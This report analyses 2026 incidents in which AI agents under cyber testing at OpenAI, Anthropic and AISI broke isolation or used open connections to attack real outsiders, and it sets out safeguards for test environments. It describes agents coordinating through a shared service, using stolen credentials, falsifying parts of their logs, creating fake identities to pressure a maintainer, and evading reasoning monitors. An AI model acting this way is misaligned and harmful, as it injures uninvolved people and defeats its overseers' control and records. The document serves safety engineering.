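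The behaviour first appeared in training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the software service. Within a week, agents in other training runs were leaving notes for each other on the service, and one had used a stranger's credential to look for a missing file on Hugging Face. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand its significance.

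On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the software service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff correctly traced the activity to the test and recognised that the agents were using the service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Two weeks later, agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time.

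This decision is hard to defend, even without hindsight, whether or not the agents had done any damage yet. OpenAI had accepted reduced safeguards because it believed the agents were isolated, and staff now had evidence that they were not. But as far as the people on call knew, the activity was still inside OpenAI's network, and they may not have had a clear rule to follow. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

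The agents carried on for another week, until their activity overloaded the service and caused an outage on 4 July. Investigators found the next day that agents had taken control of the service. The investigators took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had identified. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the following day agents had used a previously unknown flaw to get back on the internet.

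OpenAI had repaired the faults the agents had used, but it still assumed that the agents could not find another. Bravo's planners made a similar mistake when they widened the danger sector on their fallout map but kept the wrong model of the cloud. The research model was also more likely than an ordinary model to look for a way out, because some of its training took place while agents could reach the internet and communicate. After the outage, the team should therefore have raised its estimate of what the agents could do, as well as making repairs.

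Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. These failures need different remedies. In May, one team had information that never reached the people who needed it. In June, the people on call had the information and judged that the test could continue. A better monitor would have made little difference in June, because the existing one had already raised a correct alert.

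This is also a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. The claim also assumes that whoever received the page would have stopped the run.

#### Discovery

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led to a new investigation. By 20 July, staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. This was nine days after agents first ran commands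 on Hugging Face's servers and 55 days after agents first reached the internet.

OpenAI's own controls did little to limit the harm to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials, and a change that an agent proposed to Hugging Face's source code never went into use. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The agents were also trying to pass a test rather than steal money or cause damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Agents with the same access but a more destructive aim could have done much more harm.

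### Anthropic and the open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, Anthropic checked whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day, when reviewers found records that suggested internet access. By the next day they had identified three incidents, in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

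Anthropic had run these tests with Irregular, the outside firm that also tested OpenAI's models. Each was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which an agent must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic stated in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed. The prompt also set no limits on where the agent could search, so an agent that believed the prompt had some reason to treat everything it could reach as part of the exercise.

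Three models were involved, and each behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company instead and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in every run that the company was real, but continued.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
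- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone discovered it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic notified them on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents.

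In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the July review missed this incident because reviewers searched only the runs in which they believed the model could have had internet access, and a further set of runs also had it. A similar mistake about which environments were connected had caused the incidents themselves. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe.

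As far as the published accounts show, nobody at Anthropic was reading the records as the tests ran, so nobody decided to ignore a warning sign. The seven runs in the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and there were warning signs in the records, where the models wrote at length about whether the internet they had reached was real. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped.

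The registry's own security system removed the malicious package, which limited the harm more than anything Anthropic or Irregular had arranged. In September Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at the company it attacked, so the harm there was worse than the July account suggested.

### AISI and the permitted connection

AISI's test in late July compared a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI deliberately left the internet connection open because a human attacker would have one. The sandbox worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of it. But in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort rather than separate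 incidents.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Another member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

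AISI's team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the security alert on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so agents had been acting against real people for up to three days.

The most important decision came much earlier, when AISI judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for previous generations of models. Like many risk judgements, this one had no expiry date, and by its own account AISI "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had a recent reason to do so. Four days before the unsanctioned actions began, OpenAI announced that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked another company in order to pass a test. The announcement showed how such agents might use internet access, which AISI was about to give its own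 agents. AISI's staff might still have thought it irrelevant, because OpenAI's agents had escaped and theirs had no need to.

### The three cases compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure two models' full cyber ability | Measure cyber ability, usually before release | Compare a new simulated network with an existing one |
| Expected limits | No direct internet access; agents kept apart | No internet access; fictional targets | Internet for downloading tools; attacks only on simulated networks |
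| What happened | Agents broke their isolation and entered Hugging Face's systems | Agents used an open connection and entered real organisations' systems | Agents used permitted access to target real people and projects |
| Time to discovery | 9 days after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers | About three months for the April incident, seven for the January one | Up to three days |
| Decisions on warning signs | Continued after the June alert; resumed after the July outage | Nobody read the records during the tests; stopped all cyber tests when a review raised suspicion | Kept an old risk judgement; stopped all runs within an hour of the alert |
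| What limited the harm | Hugging Face's own response; the agents' narrow aim | The registry's security system; one model's decision to stop | A maintainer's refusal and another person's caution |

AISI appears to have detected its attack much faster than the other two organisations, but this was partly luck. Its monitoring flagged the agent because of how the agent sent data, and a less conspicuous agent might have continued for longer. None of the three organisations detected an attack through a monitor built to watch the test itself.

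The last row is also uncomfortable for the testers because most of the protection came from outsiders who had not agreed to take part, and whose ordinary precautions happened to be good enough. A test plan can't count on outsiders' precautions being sufficient, especially as models improve.

The label "escape" fits only OpenAI's case. In Anthropic's case, stronger barriers inside the sandbox would have done little while the connection was open, and checking the connection would have been enough. In AISI's case, the connection and the sandbox were both working as planned, so AISI would have had to restrict where the agents could go online or watch what they did there.

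### Why the agents attacked outsiders

The three main explanations offered for these incidents are unsolvable tasks, faults in the models' behaviour, and poor test design. Good evidence supports each.

#### Impossible tasks

OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from the 198 its models had never solved, although these made up only 22% of the test. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than a solved one:

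(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times.

Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work longer. Both findings fit the explanation that agents try other methods after running out of permitted ones.

Something similar happened in the other cases. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude the task had no permitted solution. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the agent had trouble reaching its fictional target and then turned to a real one.

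But an impossible task isn't enough to explain an attack. AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. And if OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the tasks, several thousand must have had unsolved tasks, yet only about 1,200 joined the unauthorised communication. Many of the rest may have been less persistent models or had less time.

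Testers can't remove every task that seems impossible, since a capability test needs some tasks beyond the model's reach. A better answer is to let the agent stop, and a test can give it credit for correctly reporting that a task is broken. The scoring then no longer favours an agent that keeps trying no matter what. OpenAI now trains its models to report broken tasks. Before they start, testers can also count the tasks that no model has solved, and give agents less time or less access on those tasks.

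#### The models' behaviour

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because the models had been told that everything was simulated and appeared to believe it. It changed its mind in September after a more thorough study, and now describes two faults. Biased reasoning is interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness is a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

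The main evidence comes from replays, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident with the malicious package and edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the preceding steps. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the original had been, which suggests that its commitment to the task affected its judgement.

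The replays also weakened a reassuring finding from July. Anthropic had emphasised that its internal research model stopped on its own after identifying the target as real. In most replays of that run, the model kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

AISI and Anthropic published further analyses of the AISI incident on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Every replay started from a point that Mythos 5 had already reached, so the 83% is not the chance of an attack in a whole run. But because all four models faced the same situation, the difference is good evidence that the choice of model matters.

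AISI also found that Mythos 5 often continued after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. In Anthropic's replays of the earlier incident, unambiguous evidence did make the model stop. The two studies used different incidents and informed the model in different ways, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, a test team would be unwise to rely on a warning in the prompt.

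OpenAI traced part of its agents' behaviour to training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts. Some of these attempts earned a reward, which made the model more likely to try again.

#### Test design

SC Media's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* quotes Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, who considers the OpenAI incident "less about models 'going rogue'" than about infrastructure and controls. He argues that an agent will take any route to its goal, so barriers must be outside the agent, where its reasoning can't override them. His argument does not depend on Amazon's business of selling computing infrastructure.

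It fits Anthropic's case best, because Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as planned. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI did have barriers outside the agents, which the agents got past by using flaws that nobody knew about. But OpenAI had also connected every agent to one shared service that could reach the internet, so a single weak point could release all of them.

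Jingxuan He, one of the creators of ExploitGym, told Bloomberg that he and his colleagues expected models to look for shortcuts and built a way to detect them. They did not foresee how far the agents would go to cheat. In *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, Doan and Anderson report his explanation that earlier models had cheated only within the sandbox and the materials provided.

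A test's instructions and safeguards also greatly affect how agents behave. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its agents attacked systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the agents ran with the instructions and supporting software of a public product instead of the lighter setup used to test research models.

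#### Weighing the explanations

The experiments suggest that the rate of attack depends heavily on both the model and the test. When researchers tested different models in the same situation, the rate ranged from 0% to 83%. When OpenAI changed the setup, the rate fell more than a hundredfold. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend) as of security. Impossible tasks made both weaknesses more likely to appear.

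The test's design is more useful than the model's behaviour to someone deciding whether to run a test, because testers can still change the connection, the instructions, the monitoring and the tasks. The model's tendencies are already fixed, and the testers may know little about them. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour of this severity, partly because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being simulated or real. A developer has good reason to study the model's faults after an incident, but those faults do not excuse a test plan that was safe only if the model behaved well.

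Newer models may behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But 30% is still far too high to rely on the newer models, and Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

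Anthropic also found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the incident with the malicious package, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them, like the model itself, to conclude that nothing was real. They would have caught the other incidents Anthropic studied in depth. OpenAI had more success with such monitors in its own case, possibly because its agents often wrote openly that they were going beyond their task.

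### What outside reviewers checked

Most of this evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong, so outside reviews are especially valuable. The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for their experiments. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' runs. This was too much for people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

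OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out the answers, but believed that the scorer would reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's summary confirms that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not benefit the agents' score. If this account is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have prevented the attack. Telling the agents how the test was scored might have removed this motive, but would also have made cheating easier.

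The two accounts also differ on how reliable the records are. The reviewers found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the reviewers evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two teams may have looked at different records or used different definitions. Either way, a test team should keep a log that its agents cannot reach, because investigating an incident depends on it.

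OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The reviewers say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. They also admit they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

The review's largest limitation is its narrow scope. It excluded the incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence, and it dealt only briefly with events before 7 July. The only detailed account of why staff let the test continue in June and restarted it in July is therefore OpenAI's own, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing the process behind those decisions. An independent account of those decisions would most help people make better ones in future.

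METR's review of Anthropic has a broader basis, because Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks with access to its staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic concerns AI research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, as The Indian Express notes, so it does not contain the review's results. AISI also plans a review by METR. The October analyses of AISI's incident were not independent, because they came from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model.

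METR runs its own tests, and it reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic's first scan missed an incident. Other testers may have had similar incidents without knowing it, particularly if they have never checked which of their environments can reach the internet.

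## Preparing the test environment

A team should settle seven things before it starts a high-stakes test of an AI agent. The first is whether the sandbox is connected to the internet, which a tester can check in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside address from inside it.

Most of the seven appear in four sets of guidance that Anthropic and the British, American and Australian governments published in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, includes practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. AISI followed on 1 October with *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which describes what the institute had changed in its own tests. NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices on 16 October. The Australian government published *Securing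 AI testing environments* (2026) on 12 November, mainly for the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests.

After its agents acted against real people in July, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on this with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. By 1 October, about eight weeks after the pause began, AISI had made the changes and could resume most of its testing, though it described the work as a first phase. Preparing properly before the first test also takes time, but a team can choose when to do that work and can finish it before anyone outside has been attacked.

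### What should be true before the first run

#### Someone has checked that the environment is sealed

This item is meant to prevent the mistake made in Anthropic's tests, where both companies assumed that a connection was closed. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had breached another company after a similar error, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Anthropic now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A single check is not enough because people change configurations and reuse them. According to a commentary in SC Media, Irregular found that one underlying fault in a single test scenario had caused the incidents its customers disclosed.

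A closed connection gives little protection if the agent can open it. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing its configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This check is itself a dangerous capability test, so people should supervise it closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies similarly recommend using AI systems to attack the controls only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

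A short trial can miss a weakness that an agent would find in a longer evaluation. If an agent would find a way out once in 200 attempts, ten trial attempts would miss the weakness 95% of the time (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95), but the agent would almost certainly find it in an evaluation of 1,000 runs. This is presumably why Anthropic suggests that testers who plan hundreds or thousands of runs should check the environment "at length".

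OpenAI did this on a large scale after the Hugging Face incident. It had removed many of the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's AI agents then found flaws in almost every remaining service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network, but still decided to train its most advanced models without internet access for now.

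Testers should also check what the agent can learn from inside the test environment. In an exercise that AISI published in April 2026, an open-source agent in a sandbox identified the institute by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators, despite AISI's countermeasures. An agent with that information has more reason to conclude that it is being tested, which may make its results harder to interpret.

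These checks take time and computation, but they cost nothing in realism.

#### The agent can reach only what the test needs

A correctly configured environment can still give an agent too much access. On 7 July 2026, AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used leading models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. The exercise was sensible, but it could not have prevented the incident later that month, because the internet connection was open on purpose.

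The usual principle is *least privilege*, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. By default, Anthropic permits one outside connection, to the service that runs the model, and keeps the access keys for that service outside the sandbox. The US agencies recommend blocking all destinations except those on an *allowlist* and sending the remaining traffic through a monitored gateway. They also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which would make it harder for agents to leave anything behind for later agents, as OpenAI's agents did on a shared service. The Australian guidance also recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

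To decide what to remove, the Australian authors recommend working out how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and network connection. For AISI's connection, which was meant for downloading tools, this would have meant asking what else an agent could do with it. Someone assigned to that question could have answered it without much difficulty.

Restricting access reduces realism more than any other item. It also takes preparation, because someone has to collect the tools and documents the agent would otherwise fetch itself. According to digit.fyi, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment with pre-downloaded tools and information the most robust approach for particularly high-risk activity.

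#### The task has a solution within the rules

Agents that could not solve a task by permitted means were more likely to go outside the test. Anthropic asks testers to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable in principle, and notes that an offline target can have the same effect as an impossible task. The minimum check is that every target is running and a known solution still works.

The hardest tests may have no known solution. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol's results alone could not have shown whether the task was impossible or just too hard for that model.

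Testers could hire specialists to break into each network first to confirm that it can be done, but that might take weeks per network. A team that used only tasks people had already solved would also never find out whether a model can do more. Testers will therefore sometimes have to use tasks that nobody has solved. In those tests, the agents may run out of permitted options, so the testers have more reason to be strict about access and monitoring.

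#### The prompt states the scope as instructions

Anthropic's prompts wrongly told its agents that they had no internet access. The company now recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction still applies if the environment differs from what the testers intended, while a false description may mislead the model about everything else it sees. The prompt should name the permitted targets and actions as well as the network limits.

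This takes very little time, but it makes the test somewhat less realistic because an attacker would not give a model such limits. A model that takes them very seriously may avoid a legitimate step and score lower.

Prompt instructions cannot replace a barrier. AISI's prompt in July named several systems as off limits, but agents still attacked outsiders. The Australian authors caution against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. A written scope is still useful even if the agent ignores it, because whoever monitors the run has something definite to compare its actions with. For this reason, Anthropic wants testers to give the monitor the scope, and the US agencies ask operators to define the intended boundaries for each agent.

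#### Someone is watching during the run

Before its incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It has since built a system that looks for attempts to probe or leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, the system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI has also introduced live monitoring.

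Some runs are too long for one person to watch. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test took 42.6 hours, more than five eight-hour shifts. In practice, a program will do most of the monitoring, and a named person has to be available to respond at any hour. The team should confirm before the first run that this person can stop a run. The Australian guidance recommends testing the emergency shutdown in advance, and the US agencies want operators to have a shutdown policy that also covers monitoring failures.

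Monitoring can also make a model look weaker than it is. If a monitor wrongly ended 1% of the remaining runs each hour, it would stop about 14% of runs that needed 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 35% of those that needed 42.6 hours. Most of the lost runs would be long ones, which may include the model's most difficult successes. Testers should repeat these runs or report them separately instead of counting them as failures.

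#### The team can reach anyone it affects

Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it only when Anthropic told them. If a team has to look for the right contact after an incident, the damage has more time to spread. Before the test, the team can list the people it would need to call, including those who run its cloud services and any public software registry the agent could reach, and decide who will call them. It can also prepare a notice for victims it couldn't identify in advance and get the authority to send it.

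The affected organisation also needs to know how to respond to such a call. SANS, a security training organisation, now asks companies in a readiness check whether their response plan covers whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers if a vendor's internal test breaches their systems.

The list takes a few hours to make and doesn't make the test less realistic. Anthropic's published practices for testers don't include notifying outsiders, which is strange given what prompted them. The US agencies cover reporting in more detail, asking organisations to meet their legal reporting duties, voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses with the government, and tell the public where appropriate.

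#### The records will support a later audit

When someone discovers a faulty configuration, investigators first need to establish which earlier runs used it. Anthropic's July review missed an incident because the reviewers were wrong about which runs could have had internet access. The SC Media commentary recommends keeping a dated record of every run that lists the version of the environment, the network policy in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguard settings, and a reference to the stored evidence. The network policy is the most important entry, because a contract that promises an isolated environment doesn't show whether the environment was isolated on a particular day.

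The commentary also suggests that a testing firm should tell its customers about a serious defect in any environment used for their runs, even if the firm discovered it during someone else's test. That seems reasonable, since several of Irregular's customers were exposed to the same fault.

The US agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, which is deleted after the run, but they also want organisations to preserve models and test environments as far as an investigation requires. A team can do both by saving a copy of the environment before deleting it. The team then has to store the copy and protect records that may contain working attacks.

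### Where the four sets of guidance differ

All four call for monitoring and limits on access, and none treats the model's good behaviour as a sufficient safeguard. They disagree mainly about the internet.

| | Anthropic | AISI | NIST, NSA and CISA | Australian government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Outside tests of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards; Anthropic also follows it internally | AISI's own tests | Training and testing of highly capable agents | Tests of AI for cyber ability or for use in cyber defence |
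| Internet access | None by default, with exceptions decided case by case | Tighter controls than before the incident | Listed destinations only, through a monitored gateway | Limited permissions, after considering how an agent could misuse the network |
| Distinctive check | The tested model tries to escape | Reassessment of the test's design | People and AI systems attack both controls and monitors | Rehearsal of the emergency shutdown |
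| Status | Commitment that Anthropic asks of testers | AISI's own commitment | Voluntary | Guidance |

Anthropic starts with no network access and asks whether an exception is safe. The US agencies assume that some agents will need a connection and focus on limiting it. The two approaches give the same result for a test that needs no outside service, because the list of permitted destinations is empty. They differ when a tester wants the agent to browse freely, which no short list of destinations can allow.

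None of these documents is a law. Dey writes in the Reuters report *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Anthropic "now requires" its practices, while Anthropic says it has asked testers to commit to them. The difference may not matter much, since Anthropic decides who gets its unreleased models. AISI has less leverage over developers, and states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for them. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained that the government's October plans also contained "no obligation on AI developers".

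### Realism and isolation

AISI had a good reason to connect its agents to the internet, since a capable attacker can look things up and download tools. A model that fails without internet access might succeed with it, so a closed environment can make a dangerous model look safe.

The earlier worked example gives a way to compare the two errors. There, a test that caught 80% of dangerous models was worth 4.0, and one that caught 70% was worth 2.2. Suppose that the first is an open test and the second is the same test with the connection closed. Internet access is then worth 1.8. If an accident would do 1,000 units of harm, the connection is justified only if it adds less than

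1.8 ÷ 1,000 = 0.18%

to the chance of an accident over the whole evaluation. In AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned action in ten runs. To stay within the limit, each of those runs could have had at most about a one-in-5,600 chance of causing harm on that scale. AISI found no evidence of harm, but several cases came close, and it is difficult to believe that the odds were that good. The values are invented, and a larger gain in sensitivity would allow more risk. Still, the gain would have to be very large to justify an open connection with agents like these.

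Closed tests can also overstate what a model could do. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A misconfiguration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, called the result a significant step up but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Testers who report a simulation result should state whether leaving out each feature probably made the task easier or harder.

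A simulation can even reproduce the behaviour that caused the trouble. In September, AISI reported that in simulations involving no real projects, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Many scientists have signed an open letter asking organisations to disconnect models with cyberattack abilities from the internet as an initial default. InfoCom reports 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If a model stays connected, the signatories want its permissions to reflect how unpredictable its behaviour is. Ava Callegari, a commentator quoted in Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, objects to treating complete isolation and open access as the only options, because isolation may hide important abilities. But she agrees that wanting a realistic test does not entitle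 testers to experiment on other people's systems.

These positions are compatible if a team has to justify each connection. Anthropic allows an exception only if the testers can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This condition is necessary, but it doesn't establish whether the connection is worth having. A request for internet access should also explain what the agent needs online, why a downloaded copy would not do, and which decision the result could change. If the model has already shown the dangerous capability in a closed environment, a connected run usually won't change any decision. A connection can be most useful when the model scores low in the closed environment and somebody is about to rely on that result.

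A team that keeps its test environment closed can try to estimate how much of a model's capability its tests miss. It could give a model with its normal safeguards harmless tasks, such as repairing faulty software, with and without internet access. If the model does much better online, the team should trust low scores from its closed tests less. This comparison exposes nobody to an attack, but it is imperfect because breaking into a network may depend on outside information more or less than repairing software does.

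### Evidence that the measures work

No evidence yet shows how much these measures lower the rate of incidents. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, called the problem with testing "surprisingly easy to fix" and praised AISI for changing its practices immediately. That is true of checking a connection or rewording a prompt, but isolating a capable agent is harder. OpenAI reduced its models' connections after July, but in September an agent in a training environment that was supposed to be offline still got onto the web and reached an outside chatbot.

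Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. The models used various misconfigurations but did not compromise any outside system. The result is mildly encouraging, but it comes from the company's own monitors and provides little evidence about measures that Anthropic was still introducing.

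Better evidence about rare incidents will take a long time to gather. Anthropic's July review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Testers would need about 70,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and ten times as many to show a tenfold reduction. At AISI, where ten of 122 runs went wrong, about 35 clean runs would be enough, but only if the models and the task stayed the same. Models change every few months, so a lower rate might come from a better-behaved model, and a higher rate from a more capable model that would have caused even more incidents in the old environment.

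Testers could learn faster by counting the attempts that their controls block as well as the incidents that get through. Blocked attempts should be more common, and comparing the two counts would help show whether the agents or the controls had changed. The US agencies' request for near-miss reports could produce this data if enough organisations choose to respond.

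## Increasing exposure in stages and stopping in time

A team that counts blocked attempts can also use the counts to decide whether to make a test larger. In *staged testing*, the team starts with the smallest exposure that would teach it something and increases the exposure only after reviewing each result. A *stopping rule* is a condition, fixed before the test, that ends or suspends it. The team needs both, because stages protect nobody if it carries on after a bad result, and a stopping rule does little if the test exposes everyone at risk before anyone can apply it.

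### The TGN1412 trial, 2006

The German company TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody that stimulated certain immune cells, hoping to treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. On 13 March 2006, a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London gave it to six healthy volunteers and a placebo to two others. All six recipients suffered multiple organ failure and almost died, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006). The two people on placebo had no such reaction (*Drug effect blamed in UK trial*, The Scientist). The Royal Statistical Society's (2007) review of how to design first trials in people notes that some of the six suffered long-term consequences.

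#### The starting dose

Monkeys had shown no ill effects at 50 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a five-hundredth of that dose. This margin was adequate only if monkeys and people respond to the drug in much the same way. According to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, the official investigators pointed out that a drug made for a human target can have a weaker effect in other animals. Bravo's planners had also added safety margins to a model that was wrong.

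A team can instead base the first dose on the drug's intended effect, starting from the *minimal anticipated biological effect level*, the smallest dose expected to have any effect in people. Laboratory measurements of how tightly TGN1412 binds imply that the first dose the researchers gave, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, would occupy about 90% of its target molecules. A dose about a hundred times smaller would have occupied 10% of them. If the researchers had started there and tripled the dose each time, they would have needed four or five increases to reach 0.1 milligrams per kilogram.

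#### Six volunteers in about an hour

Staff gave the injections about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms took roughly an hour to appear, and by then most or all of the volunteers had received the drug. Waiting two hours after the first injection would probably have limited the harm to one person.

The benefit of such a gap depends on how common the reaction is. Suppose the drug harms each person with probability p, and staff stop as soon as they see a reaction. If they treat all six people at once, the expected number harmed is 6p. If they treat one person, wait, and then treat the other five together, it is p + (1 − p) × 5p. If they wait after every person, it is 1 − (1 − p)⁶.

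| Chance of harm to each person | All six at once | One first, then five | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
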